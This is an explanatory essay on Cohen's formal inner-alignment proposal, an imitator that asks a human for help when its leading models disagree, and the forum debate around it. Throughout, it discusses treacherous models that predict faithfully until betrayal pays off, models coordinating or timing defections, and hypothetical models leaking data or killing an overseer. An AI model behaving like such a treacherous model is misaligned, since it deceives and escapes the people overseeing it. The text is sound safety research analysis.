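# Michael Cohen's "Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem" and the objection that it is intractable

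## The problem and what Cohen claimed

Inner alignment is a problem in the theory of machine learning. A training or inference process selects models that do well on the data, but a model may do well because good performance serves its own goal for the time being. Researchers call a model a mesa-optimizer if it was found by a search or learning process and itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. The worry is that a mesa-optimizer's goal may not be the one its designers intended.

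Michael K. Cohen (2021) posted *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on 18 February 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Cohen wrote that the method it describes makes it possible "to bound the extent to which mesa-optimizers could accomplish anything". The method is to "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities", where a stochastic model is one that gives probabilities for what comes next. Cohen added that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice might still be hard, and offered the work as a starting point.

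The proofs are in a paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022. The paper is about imitation learning, in which a learning algorithm (the imitator) tries to choose the actions that another agent, usually a human (the demonstrator), would have chosen. If an event would have been very unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the main theorem limits its probability when the imitator acts instead. This is the promised bound on mesa-optimizers. A careful human almost never does anything that hands control of the world to a hostile program, so if such events are also improbable when the imitator acts, a mesa-optimizer inside it is unlikely to gain that control.

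### A model that predicts well for its own reasons

The imitator in the paper is Bayesian. It starts with a set of models, each of which assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. Each model has a prior weight, which is the probability the imitator gives it before seeing any data. After each action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The rescaled weights are the posterior weights. The update depends only on the models' predictions, so two models that have made the same predictions at every step so far keep their original ratio of weights, even if they work differently inside.

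A learner is imitating a sales representative who answers clients by email, and it has two models of her. Model H is accurate. Model T gives the same probabilities as H until an outsider one day asks for the customer database. At that step, T gives "send it" a probability of 0.99, while H gives it one in a million. If T began with twice the prior weight of H, it still has twice the weight after ten thousand ordinary emails. A predictor that averages the two by weight puts the probability of sending the database at about 0.66, and if it acts on its own forecast, it sends the database. If it asks the representative instead, she refuses. T had given refusal a probability of only 0.01, so its weight falls to about a fiftieth of H's. One question is therefore enough to discredit T if the learner asks it at the right step, which it can identify because T and H disagree there.

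T is a treacherous model, meaning that it predicts correctly until a false prediction serves its goal. The set of descriptions of a sales representative can contain such a model because it has to be very rich to include a good description of a human being. In the most general version, it includes every computer program that outputs predictions. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, gave the standard example in the discussion under the post. One of the programs might simulate an alien civilization whose members work out that they are inside someone's predictor. They predict well so that updating gives their program more weight, and later use the influence this gives them.

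*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) puts the argument more generally. A rich space of models contains some malign mesa-optimizers, a powerful search narrows the space to the few models that score very well, and some of the malign ones will be among them. Demski doubts that favouring short programs can prevent this, even though T has to do everything H does and also carry a goal and a plan. A model that predicts people must already describe goals and planning, because people have them, and a short piece of added code might turn any honest model into a treacherous one. Demski sees the core of the problem as the lack of any argument that rules out mesa-optimizers in cases where one would naively expect to have one.

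T makes only one error in ten thousand steps, so it does well on the usual measures of learning, which count errors. But as Demski points out, a guarantee of very few errors is weak if an adversary can choose where they occur.

### Imitation where nothing restarts

Imitation appeals to alignment researchers because it doesn't require them to write down a goal. Shah wrote in a summary of the paper that people probably cannot specify by hand a reward function that captures what they want. But an agent that faithfully imitates a human is as safe as that human.

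Faithful imitation is difficult because a small slip can put the imitator in a situation the demonstrator would never have got into, where past demonstrations are a poor guide and the next slip is more likely. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how these errors accumulate. If a learner errs at a rate ε on the situations the demonstrator meets, the bound on its error in the situations it creates for itself is T²ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode. All the earlier formal work assumed that episodes end and the environment then restarts. That assumption fails for a driving program that doesn't get a new car after each crash. Training in a simulator would help if the simulator were accurate enough, but for many tasks it cannot be. In the paper's example of the sales representative, nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate the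 many things clients want.

Without restarts, some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it falls into what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. To avoid the trap, the agent needs outside knowledge, for example from a human it can ask.

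Engineers usually train a system first and deploy it afterwards. Cohen and colleagues object that this practice assumes away the possibility that deployment will differ greatly from training. The separation fails more completely against a treacherous model, T, because T performs perfectly in training however long training lasts, and can turn treacherous once it detects some sign that training is over. Evan Hubinger, another participant in the discussion, thought it almost impossible to hide such signs from a system good enough to be useful, because any access to internet text would reveal, for instance, what year it is.

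Cohen's imitator never finishes training. It can ask the demonstrator to act at any step, though it does so less and less often. Koen Holtman, a commenter, feared that such rare requests would leave room for a coordinated betrayal. Cohen answered that the requests would be infrequent but well timed. If the treacherous models wait for a long time, the imitator has nothing to ask about in the meantime, and it asks the moment one of them deviates. This depends on the imitator still considering the true model of the demonstrator, and much of the later argument is about that condition.

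### Whether this is the inner alignment problem

Hubinger had coined the term "inner alignment" with his co-authors in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In his first comment, he said that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". Practitioners train a neural network and hope that the resulting model does the right thing. They cannot guarantee that it is a perfect Bayesian, or anything else, and Hubinger saw that lack of control as the problem. In his view, a proof that starts with a perfect Bayesian would leave that problem unsolved.

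Hubinger had misread what parts of the mathematics represent, and Shah corrected him. In the paper, Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models. The models are candidate descriptions of the demonstrator, and any of them may itself be an optimizer, so the process can select the wrong one. The algorithm prevents this with some probability, which Shah called "clearly doing something solution-like". Hubinger agreed and marked his comment as no longer endorsed. After reading the paper more thoroughly, he wrote that he was a lot more excited about the research, but he still doubted that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, is close enough to Bayesian updating for the result to carry over. Shah also had a reservation, as he thought the paper mostly didn't address what makes inner alignment hard in practice.

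Vanessa Kosoy had called the original objection "completely unfair". Kosoy argued that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that solving it in that setting teaches a good deal about it. Kosoy considered the lack of a satisfactory mathematical theory of deep learning a separate, broader problem, more or less independent of inner alignment. Hubinger replied that most of the existential risk comes from that broader problem, the lack of worst-case guarantees for systems produced by deep learning or evolutionary search. He therefore wanted to define inner alignment in terms of that problem.

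John Wentworth thought this was a serious and common mistake. People notice that a group of problems shares a cause, meet a new problem that the cause does not quite fit, and stretch the definition to include it. This keeps them from seeing what is different about the new problem. Learned systems fail to generalize for many reasons, often without any inner agent, and Wentworth expected a term covering all these failures to hide important distinctions. He also argued that if something that is clearly an inner alignment failure can happen to an ideal Bayesian, then "we can't control what sort of model we get when we do ML" is the wrong definition. Hubinger answered that he had never changed his original definition, and that he too thought deep learning had problems beyond inner alignment.

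Wentworth and Kosoy have the stronger argument about terminology. The story of H and T shows exactly what people fear from a mesa-optimizer, and it doesn't require a neural network or limited computing power. Hubinger's claim about where the danger lies doesn't depend on how the term is defined. Demski's prospectus suggests how the two points fit together. A treacherous turn can be treated as an ordinary failure to generalize, and a strong enough guarantee of generalization would rule it out, but that guarantee would have to rule out much else too. Cohen's theorem provides a weaker guarantee in a setting where it can be proved.

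### The limits Cohen set

Vlad Mikulik worried that the leading models might all make the same mistake at once, either because they coordinate or because the method used to approximate the Bayesian calculation gives them shared flaws. He was thinking of a large collection of neural networks standing in for the set of models. Cohen conceded the point about networks and replied, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory", adding in brackets, "i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning". In the post, Cohen also states his assumption that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior weight. He argues that this is less awkward here than in theories where an agent must model the whole world, including itself, because the imitator has to model only the demonstrator and can simply be larger than the demonstrator.

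Adam Shimi pointed to a second limit, which is that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates. Developers will have strong reason to drop imitation if another approach yields superhuman systems, and Shimi thought it was bad policy to announce a solution to a major alignment problem based on such a narrow setting. Cohen replied by dividing intelligent agency into prediction and planning. Ideal planning is an expectimax calculation, which works through the possible sequences of actions and outcomes, averages over the outcomes using the predictor's probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected value. This calculation cannot introduce a goal from elsewhere, so if a perfect planner pursues such a goal, the corruption came from its predictions. Cohen concluded that in theory the inner alignment problem "regards prediction, not planning", and that a solution should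 therefore be tested on prediction.

That reasoning is sound for an exact planner, but no real system can enumerate every future. If a system plans with learned shortcuts, a mesa-optimizer could also arise there, and the theorem does not cover that case. Kosoy pointed out another gap, which Cohen agreed was worth noting. A malign model might do harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, even if it never makes a false prediction.

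### Kosoy's earlier work on delegation

The idea of asking for help under uncertainty was circulating before 2021. Demski, who called it the consensus algorithm, had heard many people discuss it in connection with inner alignment, usually less optimistically than Cohen did. Kosoy had proved theorems about it, and told Cohen that his recipe was "exactly the method" of the 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning.

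The series began with Kosoy (2017), *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay about an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward function and can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both. The essay covers very general environments but relies on what Kosoy admits is a strong assumption about how rational the advisor is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a follow-up from October 2017, weakens that assumption. Its advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one, but the agent must see its own rewards and the environment must have finitely many states.

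The 2019 paper turns the idea into an explicit algorithm for the finite setting. The agent holds a finite set of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. Before acting, it checks its preferred action against the remaining hypotheses and delegates if any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action. Kosoy proves that the agent's total loss compared with the best possible policy grows as the three-quarter power of its planning horizon, and the number of delegations as the one-quarter power. A horizon ten thousand times as long therefore means about a thousand times the loss and ten times the delegations, so both shrink relative to the time the agent has.

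Cohen asked about a trap that the advisor enters once in a billion times. The 2019 test checks only whether the advisor might ever take an action, so this one would pass, and nothing would then limit how often the agent took it. Kosoy agreed. The paper assumes that the advisor has exactly zero chance of taking an unsafe action. Kosoy thought it would be straightforward to extend this to a very small chance, but the agent's designers would need to know something about its size. Kosoy traced the difference to the two projects' aims. A delegative agent has to do nearly as well as possible, even though the advisor does not, so it needs stronger assumptions than an imitator. Cohen cared most about how much more likely an unsafe action becomes when the agent takes over from the human, if the programmers cannot say beforehand how likely it was with the human in charge.

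## How the imitator works and what is proved about it

Cohen asks how much more likely an unsafe action becomes when the imitator takes over from the demonstrator. At any single step, no action becomes more than twice as likely, as long as the imitator still considers the true model of the demonstrator plausible. This maximum factor is close to one at steps where the imitator is unlikely to ask for help. The theorems in the paper by Cohen and colleagues extend this bound to the imitator's whole lifetime.

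### The algorithm

Four equations define the imitator. The first updates the models' posterior weights using only the actions the demonstrator chose. The imitator's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator, so the weights stay the same between queries.

The second equation picks out the top set, the models that the imitator uses. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and includes each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The heaviest model always qualifies. The set never holds more than 1/α models, because the nth model on the list has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so it can qualify only if α is at most 1/n. A smaller α lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

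The third equation gives the probability that the imitator takes an action itself, which is the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives that action. Summed over all actions, these minimums equal one if the models agree and less than one if they disagree. The shortfall, θ, is the probability in the fourth equation that the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

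The imitator draws each action with the lowest probability that any of the top models gives it, and asks the demonstrator if no action is drawn. Cohen explained this in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, correcting a reader who thought the imitator picks one of the top models at random and follows it. Hubinger summarized this by saying that the imitator "only acts on consensus".

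### An example with three models

An imitator has to choose between a harmful and a harmless action. It has three models of the demonstrator, and model C is the true one.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harmful action | Probability of harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C (true) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With α = 0.2, the top set contains only A and B, since C has a tenth of the total weight and would need a fifth. The minimum probability across A and B is 0.98 for the harmful action and 0.01 for the harmless one. Because A and B are wrong in the same way, the query probability θ is only 0.01. The imitator takes the harmful action itself with probability 0.98, and a query leads to it with probability 0.01 × 0.01, for a total of 0.9801.

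With α = 0.05, C is in the top set too. The minimum for the harmful action drops to C's 0.01, the minimum for the harmless one is still A's 0.01, and θ is 0.98. The harmful action now has probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198. A predictor that averaged the three models by weight would give it 0.889.

If the demonstrator answers the query with the harmless action, C's weight rises to 0.89. A and B fall to 0.054 each, which just keeps them in the top set. If the same choice comes up again and the demonstrator gives the same answer, A and B drop out. From then on the imitator acts alone and takes the harmful action with probability 0.01, as the demonstrator would.

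The figure of 0.0198 is 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own 0.01. This is the most it could have been, because whenever the true model is in the top set,

probability under the imitator ≤ (1 + θ) × probability under the demonstrator.

The minimum for an action cannot exceed the true model's probability for it, and queries add at most θ times that probability. The paper's safety proofs depend on this inequality.

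A treacherous model in the top set can therefore never make the imitator assign an action a higher probability than the true model does. It can only lower the probability assigned to some action, which causes queries and so makes the other actions slightly more likely overall. Suppose the demonstrator chooses equally often between X and Y, and a treacherous model gives X a probability of 0.4 and Y 0.6. The minimums are 0.4 and 0.5, θ is 0.1, and Y ends up with an overall probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Cohen described this kind of nudge as one of the few options a treacherous model has left if the true model is to stay in the top set.

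### Why queries can be rare and still come in time

The imitator recalculates θ, its probability of querying, at every step from the top models' predictions for that step. Suppose the top set consists of T, the treacherous model of the sales representative, and H, the accurate one. θ is zero on every ordinary email. When the outsider asks for the database, the lowest probability either model gives to sending it is H's one in a million, and the lowest for refusing is T's 0.01. θ therefore rises to about 0.99, and the database is sent with a probability of about two in a million.

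Cohen noted that a single query interrupts a treacherous turn even if the treacherous model has many times the weight of the true one, as long as α is small enough to keep the true model in the top set. A large number of treacherous models can cause more queries, since each can err at a different step.

### The guarantees

Theorem 2 concerns the condition that the true model stays in the top set. Let *w* be the true model's prior weight, which the paper assumes to be positive (the realizability assumption). The probability that the true model is in the top set at every step, forever, is at least

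1 − α/*w*.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight. This reciprocal never rises on average, because each answer to a query is drawn from the true model's own probabilities. In the three-model example, C's weight of 0.1 has a reciprocal of 10. The harmless answer, with probability 0.99, lowers the reciprocal to about 1.12, and the harmful one, with probability 0.01, raises it to 889, so the average is still 10. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average is unlikely ever to become very large. The chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/α is at most α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's prior weight. If C's prior weight is 0.1, α = 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance that C always stays in the top set. Guaranteeing a 99% chance requires α = 0.001.

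Theorem 1 limits the queries. If *k* is the number of available actions, the sum of θ³ over all steps has an expected value of at most

*s* = *k*(24/*w* + 12)/α³.

The proof starts from ordinary prediction, in which the learner sees every outcome. In that setting, the expected sum of squared disagreements among the top models is finite, because models whose predictions keep differing from the truth lose weight. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ makes the bound apply to cubes instead of squares.

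The theorem allows infinitely many queries as long as they become less frequent over time. For example, if θ shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, the imitator might make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. In general, the expected number of queries in the first *t* steps is at most *s*^(1/3) × *t*^(2/3).

The size of *s* is a problem because it grows at least as the fourth power of 1/*w*, since Theorem 2 guarantees nothing unless α is smaller than *w*. If the true model has half the prior weight and the designers halve α to match, *s* becomes about sixteen times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness of their approach. They found only a roundabout way to prove any bound, and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

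By Theorem 3, if the true model stays in the top set, the probability that the imitator itself takes each action converges to the demonstrator's, in the same cubed sense. Without such a result, Theorem 1 would be trivial, since a learner could satisfy its limit on queries by never querying.

The last two theorems require what the paper calls fairness, which means that neither the environment's responses nor the demonstrator's choices depend on whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose the actions so far. A client who buys less after learning that a program writes the emails makes the environment unfair, and a representative who becomes careless because the imitator so rarely asks her is an unfair demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that imitation has no clear purpose if the world treats identical actions differently. That is reasonable as a definition of the task, but Kosoy pointed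 out in the discussion that a user taking an action and an AI taking it are not physically identical events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Theorem 4 shows that the KL divergence between the histories the imitator produces and those the demonstrator would have produced grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so its average per step goes to zero.

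Theorem 5 is the main result. Take any bad event that could happen within *t* steps, and let *p* be its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Write *R* for *t*²*s*/(27*p*). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

*t*²*s* / [ln *R* − 3 ln ln(1 + *R*^(1/3))]³.

To cover the case where the true model drops out, one has to add α/*w*.

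The bound goes to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. Once *p* is small enough to dominate the logarithm, going from one in a billion to one in a billion billion divides the bound by only about eight. This is because the factors of 1 + θ in the single-step inequality multiply over many steps, so their product depends on how much the imitator queries. Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, so the proof has to allow for the possibility that a rare event could consist of exactly those histories in which querying goes on much longer than usual.

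In return, the theorem needs no upper limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed such a limit, so a small rise in the probability of disaster could do only limited damage. Cohen and colleagues object that a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never letting something happen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) later made a similar objection to nearly all of learning theory, which assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. It also proposes a supervisor the agent can ask for help.

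### A simulation and the size of the bounds

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on a toy travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices for each client, and says yes to each with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the demonstrator. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps (about 1.5% of steps), averaged over 20 random seeds. It never lost a client.

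The paper shows the state of one run after 1,000 steps. For one combination of choices for the second client, models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444. The imitator used the lowest of these, which was still only half the 0.222 given by the model with the most weight, even though that model already had far more weight than any other.

The simulation is evidence that a very small α need not lead to constant querying. But it doesn't test for treachery, because each model's probabilities are fixed, so none can behave well for a thousand steps and then start behaving badly.

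The theorems' bounds are far too loose to predict so few queries. The figures here are not from the paper, but come from putting the simulation's values into its formulas, assuming a uniform prior and 17 available actions. Theorem 1 then limits the expected sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Since θ is never more than one, that sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Theorem 5 gives a probability below one only if *p* is less than exp(−(*t*²*s*)^(1/3)). Here that is about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹), which has some 27 billion billion zeros after the decimal point. Nobody could show that a human's chance of causing an accident is that small unless the accident were strictly impossible.

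One commenter asked whether the algorithm could keep the probability of catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for some small ε. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it, and he was 75% confident that this was due to a weakness in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

Theorem 2 gives some support for this. With the same uniform prior, the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most about five in a billion. As long as it stays in the set, the single-step inequality ensures that the imitator never takes an action to which the demonstrator gives probability zero. The inequality also limits the chance of actions that are merely unlikely. If the demonstrator's chance of a harmful action is at most one in a billion at every step, whatever has happened before, the imitator's is at most two in a billion. Over the 32,768 steps, that adds up to less than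 seven in a hundred thousand.

This simple sum requires the demonstrator to be careful even in situations she would never have got into herself. It also leaves out harm that builds up from individually harmless actions. Theorem 5 covers both cases because it uses only the event's overall probability under the demonstrator.

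## What happens when the true model has little or no prior weight

All the guarantees weaken as *w*, the prior weight of the true model, gets smaller. In a set of models rich enough to describe a human, *w* is tiny. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that *w* is below 2^(−10¹⁴). If every extra bit halves a program's weight, that is the weight of a program a hundred trillion bits long. Christiano wanted to know how many queries such a small weight would require.

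### One query for each wrong model

Christiano described a hard case with a demonstrator who never acts at random. The imitator has *N* equally weighted models of her, only one of them correct, and faces *N* decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts the right one. At each of the others, a different wrong model is the only one to predict a wrong action. The models therefore split *N* − 1 to one every time, and the imitator has to ask the demonstrator at every decision because it cannot tell whether the lone dissenter is the true model. Cohen noted that her answers rule out some wrong models along the way, so the decisions are not quite alike, but he accepted the conclusion.

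Since *w* is 1/*N* here, the number of queries grows as 1/*w*. The total error of an ordinary Bayesian predictor, which averages over all its models, grows only as the logarithm of 1/*w*. With Christiano's guess for *w*, the logarithm is about a hundred trillion, while 1/*w* is a number with thirty trillion digits. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their imitator resembles the learner whose queries grow as 1/*w*, and the bound they prove is even worse, growing as the fourth power of 1/*w*.

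Cohen found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. If the first thing a learner observes is a paragraph of English, at least half of the models that outweigh the true one will have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes a fixed fraction of the competing models, the number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of those models. The paper suggests using this by letting the demonstrator act alone at first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps unless most models behave almost identically during that period.

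Treacherous models do behave that way, so they survive. Cohen therefore expected the number of queries to depend ultimately on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's weight, and thought a number proportional to this ratio would be acceptable. Christiano replied that if safety in practice relies on wrong models dropping out early, a theorem ought to cover that step. Cohen agreed, but feared that formalizing it might just mean writing the informal argument in symbols and calling it "Assumption 2".

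### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that achieves roughly this dependence on the ratio. It has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each model predicts one of them with certainty. The designers must supply δ, a lower limit on the true model's prior weight, and ε, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign models. The learner starts by discarding every model with prior weight below δ. At each step, it compares the total prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0 with the total for those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all surviving models agree, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries and discards the models that were wrong.

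A lead of more than ε cannot be due to malign models alone, so the honest models would have chosen the same action without them. While the surviving weight is far above ε, the learner queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, and each answer removes about half the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight has fallen to around ε, a query may remove only one model, but each model weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ can be left. The total is

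O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ),

where O means "up to a constant factor". If ε is one in a thousand and δ one in a million, the learner makes on the order of a thousand queries, compared with a million if the number grew as 1/δ. In Christiano's hard case, nearly all the weight is on bad models, so ε/δ is close to *N* and the algorithm saves nothing.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for deterministic humans. For humans who sometimes choose at random, treacherous models could shift the probabilities a little at a time, and he expected the number of queries to grow as the square of ε/δ. The sketch also assumes that a predictor using only honest models is safe and that queries never do harm. Kosoy had called a similar assumption "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless model.

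The ratio ε/δ may be enormous. Christiano would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, an honest one took 100 bits more to write down than an effective treacherous one. That difference is only one ten-billionth of the length, but it makes ε/δ equal to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A demonstrator who answered a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years to answer that many.

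One query is still enough to rule out a single treacherous model, however much prior weight it has. But Christiano argued that if one such model is 100 bits shorter than the honest model, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the honest one, since the spare bits can hold anything. If those bits are meaningless padding, the models would all err at the same step, and one query would rule them all out. But the bits could also make each model betray at a different step, and then ruling them out would take many more queries.

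### Are honest models simpler?

Cohen's own estimate was that the honest model is shorter, because a treacherous model contains the same calculation as one of its parts.

Christiano denied that a part must be simpler than the whole. A program can generate and run another program that takes far more bits to write down. A program for an intelligent agent that works out how humans behave might be shorter than any direct simulation of a human. Cohen could answer that the honest model may do the same, but Christiano thought this was the step that needed proof. If it holds, the designers would not need an elaborate imitator, because they could use the shortest model that fits the data. Cohen accepted this. His main view was that the shortest model is honest, and he worked on inner alignment in case that was wrong.

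The argument that simulated agents would do well under a universal prior is a special case of this dispute. A universal prior considers every program and favours short ones. A short program can specify simple laws of physics under which intelligent beings evolve. A model of our world has to specify both its physics and where in that world the learner's data come from. Kosoy and Christiano called the rules for locating the data the bridge rules. Simulated beings who want influence would concentrate on places where predictions have large consequences. A model containing them might therefore need fewer bits to specify the learner's location, because the beings' motives already narrow it down.

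Kosoy at first thought this posed a dilemma. Either the simulation hypothesis doesn't shorten the description of the world much, in which case ε/δ is moderate, or it does, in which case we are probably in such a simulation ourselves and have worse problems than AI. Kosoy later withdrew the argument because it overlooked how much the simulation hypothesis shortens the bridge rules, and proposed a different prior. Under this prior, simpler physics would get more weight, but the bridge rules would come from a random machine drawn from a distribution that allows very large ones. Complicated but easily computed bridge rules would then carry only a small penalty, and the simulators would lose their advantage.

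Christiano was wary of writing down the right prior in this way, because an attacker might exploit any remaining gap, such as the choice of programming language or how a reasoner should take its own existence into account. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because a bias in the prior would favour simulated worlds that share it, and attackers who evolved there would tend to target other worlds like their own.

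In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter dispute the simulation argument and five other arguments that an advanced imitator might cause human extinction. They compare two explanations of the learner's data. The first is that intelligent beings pick an important and exploitable world at random and broadcast observations from it. The second is that the data simply come from a random important and exploitable world. Cohen and Hutter consider the second much simpler because it leaves out the beings. They add that the beings also have to find the right location, so specifying it adds the same complexity to both explanations. They also argue that if the first explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

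Two of Christiano's remarks from 2021 still count against this rebuttal. One is that the second explanation has to define "important and exploitable", whereas the first can leave the beings to work out a definition, and a program that produces a definition may be shorter than the definition itself. The other concerns our own lives. Christiano held that the priors people can write down differ from the ones they really have, so a formal predictor could favour a hypothesis that its designers would rightly dismiss. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the two explanations. The rebuttal makes a large ε/δ less plausible, but designers could not derive a value of α from it.

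Cohen and Hutter also argue, more generally, that an imitator that caused human extinction would be a very poor imitation, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept extinction if they did. This is a good reason to expect an accurate imitator to be safe, although there is no record of how people act once they have such power. But the argument does not show that treacherous models have little weight, because such a model is accurate until it acts treacherously.

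Cohen and Hutter's reply to the idea that training might produce a deceptive neural network is relevant here. Such a network must contain one part that predicts humans and a second part that has its own goals but passes those predictions on throughout training. Cohen and Hutter argue that a constant could do the second part's job, so training should put the second part's parameters to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument".

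### How small α has to be

Holtman constructed an example of what happens if the designers overestimate *w*. In it, an imitator has 10¹⁰ equally weighted models, only one of which describes the demonstrator correctly. The others are planners with goals of their own, and they know that the demonstrator keeps a hammer to smash the machine if it misbehaves. They imitate her perfectly until she is distracted, and then all choose the action that kills her.

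With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set has room for 10⁴ models. All the weights are equal, so the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, and the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the top models' predictions agree and the imitator kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻¹¹, all 10¹⁰ models are in the top set, and the true model's different prediction triggers a query.

For all of *N* equally weighted models to qualify, α must be at most 1/*N*. An α of 1/*N* is just low enough here because every model is deterministic and the true one never loses weight. A demonstrator who sometimes acts at random can temporarily lower the true model's weight, and Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*. They cannot give general advice on estimating *w* because it depends on the prior.

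Cohen had said that wrong models disappear from the posterior once they err. Holtman showed that this offers little protection if α is too large. After the killing, the treacherous models disagree about what to do next, so the imitator queries the dead demonstrator and records that she does nothing. The models that predicted further action lose their weight, and the imitator then does nothing forever.

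### Models that coordinate

Hubinger suggested that treacherous models might cooperate by copying the true model until it drops out of the top set, and only then defect together. But models that make the same predictions keep the same relative weights, so copying the true model would not help push it out. Cohen answered that the true model never drops out if α is low enough, and drops out soon if α is too high.

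The models could instead try to exhaust the demonstrator with queries. If each attacks at a different step, the imitator has to query as often as possible, and the operators might eventually raise α to save effort. Cohen doubted that any model would volunteer to attack early, because it would lose its weight to the benefit of models with other goals, and models that never interact can't reward or punish each other. Hubinger replied that some models in the set would cooperate anyway. Cohen expected these to need a longer description and so to have less weight. Ofer, another commenter, thought the models' goals might overlap enough for one to prefer another's success to its own near-certain failure. Cohen thought most would see little value in either outcome.

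Christiano argued that treacherous models need not cooperate. If many models strike at the best moment, the imitator is likely to ask for help then, so a selfish model does better by choosing a less crowded moment. Suppose there are a billion competent treacherous models and the designers allow only a billion queries. Then the designers should expect to lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. Cohen replied that disagreement between models triggers the query, so the imitator does not decide in advance where to look. That is correct if the demonstrator answers every time and the true model remains in the top set. A fixed budget of queries breaks the first condition, and Christiano's argument then applies. Cohen preferred to limit the long-run share of steps that need a query, so he could also count a long delay between attacks as a success.

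### When no model is exactly right

If the true model is missing from the set, *w* is zero rather than small, and the theorems do not apply. Cohen and colleagues concede that this will happen in many real settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person in some way. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they do not prove this.

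Cohen defended the assumption in the post by arguing that an imitator can be larger than the human it models. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* disputes that this makes the assumption realistic. Even if Demski's behaviour were deterministic and depended on only 100 neurons with ten meaningful states each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidates for an exact copy. An inexact copy will sometimes predict worse than a rival model that happens to guess right.

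Demski illustrated this with a learner imitating a woman named Sally, who has firm opinions on flowers, butter and many other small things. An honest model predicts her opinions on flowers, while a treacherous one predicts her opinions on butter. If butter becomes important in Sally's life for a while, the honest model may fall so far in the ranking that it drops out of the top set. Without a true model, the ranking can also switch back and forth forever, so a top set of any size isn't guaranteed to keep an honest model.

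Cohen answered that, for each piece of knowledge, a rich set of models would contain both an honest and a treacherous model that had it. Both kinds would then be equally likely to benefit from luck, and only their relative weight would matter. Demski had not thought of it that way and was undecided. This answer requires every well-informed treacherous model in the set to have an honest counterpart with the same knowledge. Cohen said he had no method for generating models that would reliably include these counterparts.

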